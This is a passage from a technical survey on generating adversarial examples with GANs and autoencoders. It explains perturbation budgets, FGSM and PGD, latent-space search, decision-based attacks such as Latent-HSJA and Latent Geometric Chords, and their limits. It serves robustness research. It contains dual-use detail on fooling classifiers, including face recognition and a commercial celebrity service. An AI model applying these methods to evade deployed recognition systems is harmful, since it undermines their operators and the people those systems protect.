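# Generative adversarial networks as a source of adversarial examples

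## Adversarial examples, generators and latent space

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one can produce new data, most often images, resembling the training data. An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong although people still recognise what it shows. Researchers described adversarial examples in 2013 and GANs in 2014, and by 2017 they were using the image-producing network of a GAN as a convenient way to make adversarial examples. The model under attack, such as an image classifier or a face-recognition model, is called the target model.

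### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their own choosing. For an image $x$ of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a chosen label $l$, the problem is

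$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $r$ is the perturbation, the array of numbers added to the pixels. Solving this exactly for a deep network is too hard. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's loss, a number that is low when the classifier favours the label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped. AlexNet then called a whole set of unrelated pictures ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

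Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

A *targeted* attack aims for one particular wrong label. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any label other than the true label, which is the class that people would give the image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats untargeted attacks as strictly weaker, because an attacker who can reach every wrong label can choose the one that needs the smallest change to the image. The distinction matters for reading results because on ImageNet, a photograph collection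 usually divided into 1,000 classes, mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an untargeted success.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced patterns that mean nothing to a person but that classifiers label as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. These "fooling images" expose a weakness in classifiers, but they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense because they have no true label for the classifier to get wrong.

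Most attacks look after the human half by capping the size of the change. The cap is the *perturbation budget*, and a norm measures it:

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $v = x'-x$ is the difference between the altered image and the original. With $p=2$ this is ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change slightly. The $L_0$ distance is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. The most common choice is $L_\infty$, the greatest change to any single pixel value. A budget $\epsilon$ in this norm lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$.

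Papers report perturbation budgets on different scales, so the raw numbers can mislead. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) allowed 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 8 is out of 255, or about 0.03 on the MNIST scale, so the CIFAR-10 budget is about a tenth of the MNIST one. Digits tolerate the larger budget because they are almost black and white, and people can still read them through a lot of grey.

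None of these norms accurately measures how similar two images look to people, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left puts it far from the original under all of them, though nobody would notice the change. Much of the work with GANs therefore drops the limit on distance and accepts any realistic image that the target model gets wrong, which is called an "unrestricted" adversarial example.

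### Two baseline attacks

Later comparisons keep returning to two attacks that involve no generator. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

$J$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an image $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the image shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attack changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, by the maximum amount allowed, in a single step.

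Goodfellow and colleagues explain the success of the fast gradient sign method by adding up small effects. If a unit of the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts that sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, the sum moves by more than 10, although no pixel visibly changes. In their demonstration, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

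Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

$L$ is again the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to within the budget after each step. For an $L_\infty$ budget, it clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$.

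Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better within the same budget. If that is right, a GAN is unlikely to produce much stronger attacks against a fully exposed model. Its advantage would have to be speed, the appearance of the images, or needing less access to the target.

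### Access and transfer

Both baselines are *white-box* attacks, which need the target model's architecture and weights to compute a gradient for every image. Xiao and colleagues coined "semi-whitebox" for attacks that use the target model's internals only while training a generator. Once trained, the generator produces new attacks without using the target again. A *black-box* attacker never sees the internals and can at most send the model inputs, called queries, and observe its outputs.

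*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, also lists "grey-box" attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. In the semi-white-box case, the attacker instead knows everything for a limited time.

Black-box attacks are possible partly because adversarial examples *transfer*: an image made to fool one model often fools another. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between six simple MNIST classifiers and found that between 2% and 87.1% of the examples fooled a model they were not made for, depending on the pair. A high transfer rate between two models is therefore weak evidence about a third. Transfer also differed by direction. Examples made on a network with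 200 units per hidden layer caused 20.3% errors on one with 100 units per layer, while examples made on the smaller network caused 6.6% errors on the larger one.

The *success rate* of an attack is the share of attempts that achieve its goal. It depends on the goal, since a targeted attack must make the model output a chosen label, while an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong label. It also depends on whether the researchers first discard images that the model already misclassifies.

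### The game between generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up training as a contest. The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers and returns an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. They play for a single quantity:

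$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when $D$ classifies real images as real, and the second is high when it classifies generated images as generated. Training adjusts $D$'s parameters to raise the sum of the two terms and $G$'s parameters to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to police, with each side improving because the other does.

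In practice, training alternates between one or more gradient steps for the discriminator, on a batch of real and generated images, and one step for the generator. Training tends to stall early on because the discriminator distinguishes crude generated images from real ones so easily that the second term gives the generator almost no gradient. The usual fix is to train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point and a much stronger gradient at the start.

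For a fixed generator whose images follow a distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

With this discriminator, the generator minimises $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they match. In the ideal game, the generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

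Real training has no such guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the objective is neither convex in the generator's parameters nor concave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence results do not apply. One common failure is collapse, in which many vectors $z$ give the same image. This limits an attacker in practice, because searching a generator's outputs can only find images that the generator can make.

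This game does not involve the target model. "Adversarial" in the name of a GAN refers to the contest between $G$ and $D$ over realism, and an ordinary GAN image is an adversarial example only if another model misclassifies it. "Adversarial training" also has two meanings. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019) uses it for GAN training, while Mądry and colleagues use it for training a classifier on attacked images to make it more robust to attack.

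### Latent codes, inversion and StyleGAN

The vector $z$ is the *latent code* of the image $G(z)$, and the *latent space* is the set of all possible codes. A code often has 100 or 512 numbers, while a colour image of a million pixels has three million.

Nearby codes produce similar images. One reason is continuity, since a small enough step in $z$ changes each pixel only slightly. The other is that the discriminator penalises implausible images from any code during training, which pushes the images between two good ones towards realism too. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect by moving in a straight line between two codes, which gradually turned a handwritten 1 into a 5.

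That example also shows the main difficulty with latent-space attacks. At some point on the line the digit really becomes a 5, and from there on a classifier that outputs "5" is correct. A tight limit on pixel changes almost guarantees that the true label stays the same, but closeness in latent space is a much weaker guarantee.

A generator on its own only turns codes into images. To attack a given photograph through latent space, an attacker needs the opposite, a code whose image reproduces the photograph. Finding one is called *inversion*. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, write it as

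$$z^* = \arg\min_z \ell(G(z),x),$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. An attacker can run this optimisation for each image, which is slow and sensitive to the starting point, or train an encoder network to guess the code in one pass, which is fast but can lose details such as a person's identity. Hybrid methods refine the encoder's guess by optimisation. Inversion can reach some way beyond the training data: with the method in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), a GAN gave good reconstructions of handwritten characters from alphabets that it had never seen.

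The reconstruction $G(z^*)$ is rarely a perfect copy, so the image has already changed before any attack begins. A fair experiment has to check that the target model still classifies the reconstruction correctly without the attack.

Label conditioning lets the user choose which class of image the generator produces. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed a class label $y$ to both networks, so the discriminator assesses whether an image is realistic for that label. On MNIST, $y$ determined which digit their generator produced and $z$ determined the handwriting. A later variant, the auxiliary-classifier GAN, also trains the discriminator to predict the class. An attacker can hold $y$ fixed and vary $z$, treating the requested class as the true label. This assumes that the image shows the requested class, which is false when the generator draws the digit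 badly.

Many attacks on faces use StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) designed to separate visible properties from one another in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. In an ordinary GAN, the latent codes must follow a fixed distribution, which bends the latent space. For example, if the training set contains no long-haired men, no region of the latent space should produce them. The directions for hair length and sex then have to curve around the gap, so a step along one also changes the other.

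StyleGAN first passes $z$ through a small eight-layer network to obtain a second vector $w$, also of 512 numbers. Because $w$ need not follow a preset distribution, training can remove much of the curvature in the latent space. The vector $w$ then controls every layer of the network that generates the image. Early layers set pose and face shape, while late layers mostly set colour and fine texture.

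The space of these vectors is called $\mathcal{W}$. Inversion methods often use a larger version, $\mathcal{W}^+$, with a separate vector for each of up to 18 layers, for a maximum of 9,216 numbers. Xia and colleagues note that $\mathcal{W}^+$ reproduces real photographs more faithfully, but the resulting codes are harder to edit cleanly. Editing means moving a code along an *attribute direction*, a line in latent space along which one visible property changes, such as age or a smile.

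### What the generator does in an attack

Attackers use generators in three main ways. In the simplest, the attacker takes a trained generator and, without changing its weights, searches for a code $z$ such that the target model misclassifies $G(z)$ while people still see the intended class. The search may start from an inverted photograph or from random numbers, and it may use gradients through both networks or queries to the target model. Attribute edits restrict this search to a few directions with a visible meaning. This makes the change easy to describe (the face got older) but gives the attacker fewer codes to try.

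Xiao and colleagues instead train a generator to produce the attack. It takes an image and returns noise to add to it, and its training objective includes both the target model's loss and the discriminator's output. This *one-pass generator* needs only a single forward pass for each new image because all the searching happens during training.

A generator can also produce *universal perturbations*, single noise patterns that change the model's answer on most images they are added to. The generator therefore does not need to see the image under attack. *NAG* (2017) uses a GAN-like framework to model a distribution of adversarial perturbations, so that each random vector yields a different pattern.

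Surveys categorize these attacks differently. Guo and colleagues separate gradient-based attacks from attacks with generative models, but a gradient search through a GAN's latent space fits both categories. Their "latent-space attacks" also include any manipulation of a model's internal representations, with or without a GAN. A closer parallel comes from work on diffusion models, newer image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists six roles for such a model, including a generator trained to attack and a frozen one whose latent space the attacker searches.

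A generative model can also be the victim of an attack, which is another of the six roles. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked networks that compress an image into a latent code and then rebuild the image from that code. In their scenario, an attacker supplies a harmless-looking picture of a kitten, and a sender chooses to send it. The receiver's decoder then turns its code into a different picture chosen by the attacker, such as a request for money. This is a separate subject because the generative model itself makes the mistake, whereas in the attacks described above it supplies the image or noise that causes a target model to make one.

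## Searching the latent space around a given image

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a particular photograph can invert the photograph into a latent code, change the code slightly, and query the target model with the image the generator produces from it. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) develops this kind of attack for images and text. The attack uses only the target model's outputs, so it works even on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient to follow.

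### The nearest code that changes the answer

Take an image $x$, a classifier $f$, a generator $G$ and an encoder $I$, called the inverter. Zhao and colleagues define a *natural adversarial example* as

$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

The attacker looks for codes whose images the model classifies differently from $x$, and wants the one closest to the code of $x$. Distance in latent space replaces the perturbation budget, and nothing limits how many pixels change or by how much.

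This definition doesn't use the true label, so a 3 that the generator redraws as a proper 8 still counts if the classifier labels it "8". The constraint also uses the classifier's label for $x$, not for the reconstruction $G(I(x))$. If the classifier already labels the reconstruction differently from $x$, the attack succeeds before the search begins.

A lot therefore depends on the inverter. Zhao and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN, a variant with more stable training, and then train the inverter separately to minimise

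$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(z, I(G(z)))\big].$$

The first term penalises any difference between a real image and its reconstruction from the inverter's code. The second penalises the inverter for failing to recover a random code from the image generated from it. Without the second term, the inverter could map real images to parts of the latent space that were not sampled when training the generator, where small steps might produce nonsense. $\mathcal{L}$ is Euclidean distance for images and Jensen–Shannon distance for text, and $\lambda$ is 1 in both cases. Refining the inverter's estimate for each image improved the adversarial examples further.

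### Widening shells and a faster alternative

The basic search samples random codes in thin shells around the starting code $z' = I(x)$. Zhao and colleagues used shells 0.01 wide and, for images, drew 5,000 samples from each.

Suppose the image is a handwritten 5 that LeNet, a small neural network, labels correctly. The attacker draws 5,000 random vectors no longer than 0.01, adds each to $z'$ to get 5,000 new codes, generates an image from each code and queries LeNet with the images. If LeNet labels them all "5", the attacker draws another 5,000 vectors with lengths between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. If the first wrong label comes in the twentieth round, at a distance of just under 0.2, the attack has used 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 queries. The attacker keeps the code nearest to $z'$ among those that changed the label in that round.

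That example is optimistic. Zhao and colleagues report an average distance of 1.61 for LeNet, which the basic search would reach after about 161 shells and 805,000 queries. For their random forest, the average distance is 1.24, which would take about 620,000 queries.

Random sampling wastes most of these queries. If the boundary between two answers is roughly flat near $z'$, only the part of a step that points straight at the boundary brings the code closer to it. The digit codes have 64 numbers, and in 64 dimensions a random step of length 1 typically moves the code about 0.125 in any given direction. The best of 5,000 such steps moves it only about 0.43. The search therefore tends to cross a flat boundary at around twice the minimum distance, so the distance to the code it returns is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one.

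The faster version, *hybrid shrinking search*, goes from coarse to fine. It first spreads its samples over all distances from zero to some upper limit. If any of them change the answer, the distance of the nearest one becomes the new upper limit. If none do, the lower limit moves halfway towards the upper one, which makes the next batch denser. Once the range is narrower than one shell, the search works inwards from the best code found so far, one shell at a time, and stops after a set number of empty shells in a row. Zhao and colleagues found this version about four times faster, with similar results. If the number of queries falls by the same factor, the 100,000 in the example become about 25,000.

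They describe both searches as guaranteed to find an adversarial example, but a search that goes far enough may reach a code for a different digit.

Later work replaces blind sampling with more selective searches. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025), for instance, uses evolutionary search in a generative model's latent space. The search scores a population of latent codes and derives new candidates from the better ones.

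### Digits, churches and sentences

Zhao and colleagues trained a GAN on the 60,000 MNIST training images and attacked two digit classifiers, a forest of five trees with 90.45% test accuracy and LeNet with 98.71%. The attack changes pen strokes rather than scattered pixels. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 makes LeNet classify it as a 3. For 78 of 100 test digits, the example that fooled LeNet was farther from the original than the one that fooled the forest.

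A pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question tested whether the results look natural. People judged 88% of the examples against the forest and 71% of those against LeNet to look handwritten. They also preferred these changes to those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not ask which digit people saw, so the pilot does not show how often the examples kept their true label. They concede that some of the more distant examples seem to belong to another class.

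This problem is easier to see in their colour photographs. They trained a GAN on 126,227 images each of churches and towers, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and attacked a classifier that told the two apart with 71.3% accuracy. To turn "church" into "tower", the search sharpened a roof, narrowed a building or changed a tree into a tower. Once a picture contains a new tower, "tower" is arguably the correct label. The classifier was also easy to fool, since it mislabelled more than a quarter of ordinary photographs. The pairs of original and altered images are more useful as hints about what the classifier responds to than as evidence of a strong attack.

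Latent search is better suited to text than to images, because noise added to a sentence can't be imperceptible. Zhao and colleagues used a network that encodes sentences as continuous vectors and decodes vectors back into sentences, and they trained a GAN on those vectors. The training data were 570,000 sentence pairs. The target models classified each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

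One pair of sentences described a man grilling and a man walking his dog, which contradict each other. Changing the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog" made the weakest of three classifiers label it as following from the first. The strongest classifier, with 89.04% accuracy, required larger changes, some of which alter the meaning. In a pair whose first sentence described a man walking among large trees, the search replaced "lost in the woods" with "lost in a bed" in the second, and the classifier's label changed from neutral to contradiction, which looks correct. In a pilot with 20 pairs and four responses per question, people judged 78% of the sentences generated against this classifier to be grammatical, but only 58% to be similar to the original.

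Zhao and colleagues also ran the search on Google Translate in October 2017, looking for English sentences with two verbs whose German translation dropped one of them. The translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating". Anyone who reads both languages can see the mistake, so there is little doubt here about the true label.

### Following the decision boundary with labels alone

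A failed query in the shell search provides almost no information. Decision-based attacks also use only the target model's final label, but they get more information from each query by staying close to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed one for pixels. In its targeted form, the attacker starts from an image that the model already assigns to the desired class and moves it towards the photograph under attack, called the source, while keeping the desired label. Each round begins with a binary search along the line to the source, which finds a point $x_t$ on the boundary. The attacker then adds $B$ small random perturbations to that point, queries the model with each, and averages their directions $u_b$:

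$$\widetilde{\nabla S} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

Here $\phi$ is $+1$ if the model still gives the desired label and $-1$ if it does not, and $\delta$ sets the size of the perturbations. The average adds directions that keep the label and subtracts those that lose it, so it points away from the boundary and into the desired class. The attacker steps in that direction, and the next binary search brings the image back to the boundary, usually closer to the source than before. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the number of samples grows with the square root of the round number, and the step size is the remaining distance to the source divided by the same root.

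Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, moved this procedure into the latent space of StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. Their attack, Latent-HSJA, encodes both the source and an image of the target class in $\mathcal{W}^+$, which gives two codes $w_{src}$ and $w_{trg}$. It starts at $w_{trg}$ and solves

$$\min_{w_{adv}} \|w_{src} - w_{adv}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(G(w_{adv})) = y_{trg},$$

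where $F$ is the target model and $y_{trg}$ the desired label. Every image along the way is a generated face, whereas the pixel version passes through noisy blends of two photographs.

To test it, Na and colleagues trained a ResNet18 classifier to recognise 307 celebrities, with 87.82% accuracy, and attacked it with 100 images that it classified the same way before and after reconstruction. The success rate is 100% by construction, because the attack never leaves the target class. Additional queries instead make the adversarial image more like the source. Na and colleagues measured this resemblance with SIM, a similarity score based on a face-recognition model, and with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two images and is lower when the images are more alike.

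| Queries | SIM, pixel attack | SIM, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, pixel attack | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent attack does much better than the ordinary pixel attack up to 5,000 queries. It improves very little after that, and by 20,000 queries the pixel attack is better on both measures. Na and colleagues suggest running the latent attack first and then the pixel attack. The scores in the table also make Latent-HSJA look better than it is, because they compare the adversarial image with the reconstruction of the source, not with the actual photograph, and so leave out any likeness lost in the inversion.

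With permission, they also attacked Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, which recognizes more than 10,000 people. Using about 20,000 queries per image, which cost $20 at the price they quote, the attack reached an average SIM of 0.694 and LPIPS of 0.125 over five runs. The resulting images resemble their sources less than those made with 1,000 queries to the 307-person model. Five runs are few, but they show that the attack is feasible against a commercial system.

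An attacker who has no photograph of the target person can find a starting image by generating random faces. In 80,000 queries, a StyleGAN trained on the same celebrity collection produced at least one face for each of the 307 identities. Na and colleagues do not count these faces as adversarial examples, because a face that the model labels as a certain person may look like that person.

### Latent Geometric Chords

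*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a remedy for the weaknesses of Latent-HSJA. The method changes both the search path and how a latent code becomes an image.

The path comes from *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023), a pixel attack. HopSkipJumpAttack steps in the estimated direction and then searches along a straight line, so a round can make no progress if the estimate is poor. *CGBA* instead searches along a semicircle that bulges in the estimated direction and whose diameter runs from the source to the current boundary point. One end has the original label and the other lies on the boundary of the adversarial region, so the attacker can always find a crossing between them. The search also cannot move the image farther from the source, because every point on the semicircle is at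 least as close to it as the current boundary point.

If the boundary is flat, the line from the source to the crossing meets it at 90 degrees, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. The crossing is then the nearest boundary point to the source in that plane, even if the estimated direction was somewhat wrong. This argument does not hold for strongly curved boundaries, which are common in targeted attacks. For these, Reza and colleagues use a variant called CGBA-H, which starts from the other end of the arc, looks for a point that is still adversarial, and then searches straight towards the source.

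Khine and colleagues run the semicircular search on latent codes. They do not use a GAN. Their codes come from an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image with an encoder $E$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $G$. For a photograph $x_0$ with code $z_s = E(x_0)$, a new code $z$ gives the image

$$x_{final} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s),$$

clipped to valid pixel values. The attack never shows the target model a reconstruction. It decodes the old and new codes, takes the difference and adds it to the untouched photograph. If the decoder blurs both images in the same way, the blur cancels. The "chord" of the title is this difference, which joins two points on the surface of images that the decoder can produce.

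The search uses 30 queries to estimate the boundary's direction in the first round, and this count grows with the square root of the round number. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore allows about 60 rounds, not counting the queries used to search along the arc.

A targeted attack also needs a starting code in the desired class. Encoding an image of that class directly works poorly because the formula would add the source's reconstruction error to it, so Khine and colleagues subtract this error from the image first. If the result still falls outside the desired class, they adjust the code with up to 50 gradient steps. This step fits poorly with the black-box setting, because an attacker who sees only labels cannot get these gradients from the target model.

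The experiments cover photographs of objects from ImageNet, scenes from Places365 and celebrity faces from CelebAMask-HQ. For each object or scene classifier, Khine and colleagues used 200 images for untargeted attacks and 200 pairs for targeted ones. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the average $L_2$ norm of the perturbation was as follows.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
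|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 61.9 | 49.6 | 37.0 | 21.6 |
| CGBA | 88.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 77.9 |
| CGBA-H | 76.5 | 68.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 65.9 | 41.9 | 24.3 | 12.8 |

The paper's headline result is a perturbation six times smaller than CGBA's. CGBA does badly at targeted attacks, and Reza and colleagues had already replaced it with CGBA-H for that purpose. Compared with HopSkipJumpAttack, the best of the pixel attacks in this test, the perturbation is about 1.7 times smaller at 10,000 queries and no smaller at 1,000.

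Images from Latent Geometric Chords look better by automatic measures. Their structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images, averaged 0.960 at 10,000 queries, against 0.726 for HopSkipJumpAttack. In untargeted attacks it reached 0.977 with 1,000 queries, against 0.546. In some untargeted cases, pixel attacks still make smaller changes, measured by raw distance. On a vision transformer, a more recent type of classifier, the pixel attack CGBA had an average perturbation of 1.7 after 10,000 queries, against 3.1 for Latent Geometric Chords.

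For faces, Khine and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.0029 after 10,000 queries on identity recognition, against 0.053 for Latent-HSJA. The gap is probably real, but its size means little because the Latent-HSJA figures come from Na and colleagues, who tested their own classifier and measured against reconstructions. Khine and colleagues also compare SIM scores, which they call "structural similarity", although Na and colleagues took theirs from a face-recognition model. Even on these figures, Latent-HSJA has the lower LPIPS in one comparison, gender classification at 1,000 queries, with 0.052 against 0.111 for the newer attack.

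### What limits the search

The most obvious limit is inversion error, because a generator cannot reproduce what it never learned to generate. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) counted objects in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated scenes and found that their church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. When they inverted photographs containing these things, the generator left them out altogether instead of distorting them, and filled in a plausible scene. An attack that starts from such a reconstruction has already lost part of the photograph, and a person comparing the two would notice.

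Better inversion helps an attack only up to a point. Na and colleagues found that optimising a latent code separately for each image fitted the image too closely and could make their attack fail, so they used an encoder instead. *Image Inversion*, a survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), finds that work on GAN inversion has declined each year as researchers have moved to diffusion models, so GAN inversion is unlikely to improve much further.

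Latent Geometric Chords largely removes this limit. At $z = z_s$ its output is exactly the original photograph, regardless of the decoder's errors. When Khine and colleagues switched off the subtraction and used the decoder's output directly, the images became blurred and their colours shifted. However, the final image is no longer the direct output of a generator. Adding a difference to a photograph does not guarantee a realistic image, so in this respect the method is closer to the old pixel attacks, with smoother noise.

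The latent space has far fewer dimensions than the image space, so the generator can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. Those close to a given photograph may not include any that the target model gets wrong. But a smaller space is easier to explore. For a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the true direction and an estimate from $B$ queries is about $\sqrt{2B/\pi d}$ when $B$ is much smaller than $d$. With 100 queries, this is 0.08 in the 9,216 dimensions of $\mathcal{W}^+$ but only 0.02 in the pixels of a 224-by-224 image. This would explain why Latent-HSJA starts so well and then stalls, since it finds good directions with few queries but soon runs out of nearby images.

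Khine and colleagues claim to ease this limit by doubling the dimension of the search space. They prove that the set of all chords has dimension at most $2k$, where $k$ is the dimension of the codes. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the search space is any larger. More importantly, the bound applies when both ends of the chord can move, while in an actual attack $G(z_s)$ stays fixed. The attack can therefore reach only a shifted copy of the decoder's usual outputs. The shift is useful because it makes that surface pass through the photograph, but the surface still has at most $k$ dimensions.

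Most GANs also generate only one kind of image. Zhao and colleagues trained a new one for each collection, and the StyleGAN2 model behind Latent-HSJA draws only faces. The 2026 method improves on this by using a single autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, for objects, scenes and faces. The results still depend on which autoencoder is used. In targeted attacks on the vision transformer, replacing one based on the VGG16 network with one based on ResNet-50 raised the average perturbation at 10,000 queries from 6.3 to 10.9. This kind of search does not require a GAN. In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) had earlier perturbed the codes of a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over codes.

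The hardest limitation to remove is that latent distance does not always match perceived distance. All the attacks in this section look for the nearest code, assuming that nearby codes give images that people find similar. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) warned that this is not true in general. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) tested it on 600 random pairs of encoded faces and found that distance in $\mathcal{W}^+$ did not consistently match a perceptual distance computed by a neural network. Na and colleagues saw this problem in their results, where some images were unconvincing even though their codes were very close to that of the source image.

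One repair is to measure a step in latent space by what it does to the image. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output with respect to the code, a small step $dz$ changes the image by $J\,dz$. Its squared length is then

$$dz^\top J^\top M J\,dz,$$

where $M$ describes how to measure distance between images. As *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out, this only moves the problem. If $M$ is the identity matrix, the result is ordinary pixel distance, with all its faults. If $M$ comes from the internal features of a standard classifier, it inherits the weaknesses that make the classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. Latent Geometric Chords does not attempt such a repair. It minimises plain latent distance and checks the appearance of the images afterwards.

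Automatic checks can miss a change in the true label, which is the most important failure. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that images from latent search usually pass automated validity checks because they resemble the training data, yet people may find them unrecognisable or see a different class. One generator did poorly at preserving the labels of house-number photographs and at producing recognisable images on ImageNet. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), which compared GANs with variational autoencoders and diffusion models, relied on human assessors to judge validity and labels. Khine and colleagues used no human judges. An SSIM of 0.99 makes a changed label unlikely, but they required only 0.75 for a targeted attack to count as a success, and at that level a changed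 label is much harder to rule out.

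## Making adversarial images from scratch

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread a stop sign can use a new sign with a different font or size instead of copying an existing one, provided people still recognise it as a stop sign. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) built an attack on this idea in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. The attack starts from a class label and a random latent code, so it loses no detail by inverting a photograph. But there is also no original image to supply the true label, so someone has to check what each new image shows.

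### Perturbed and unrestricted examples

Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of all images that look realistic to people. An oracle $o$, which stands for human judgement, gives the true label of every image in this set, and $f$ is the target model. For a set of test images $\mathcal{T}$, Song and colleagues define *perturbation-based* adversarial examples as

$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid \exists x'\in\mathcal{T}:\ \|x-x'\|\le\epsilon,\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

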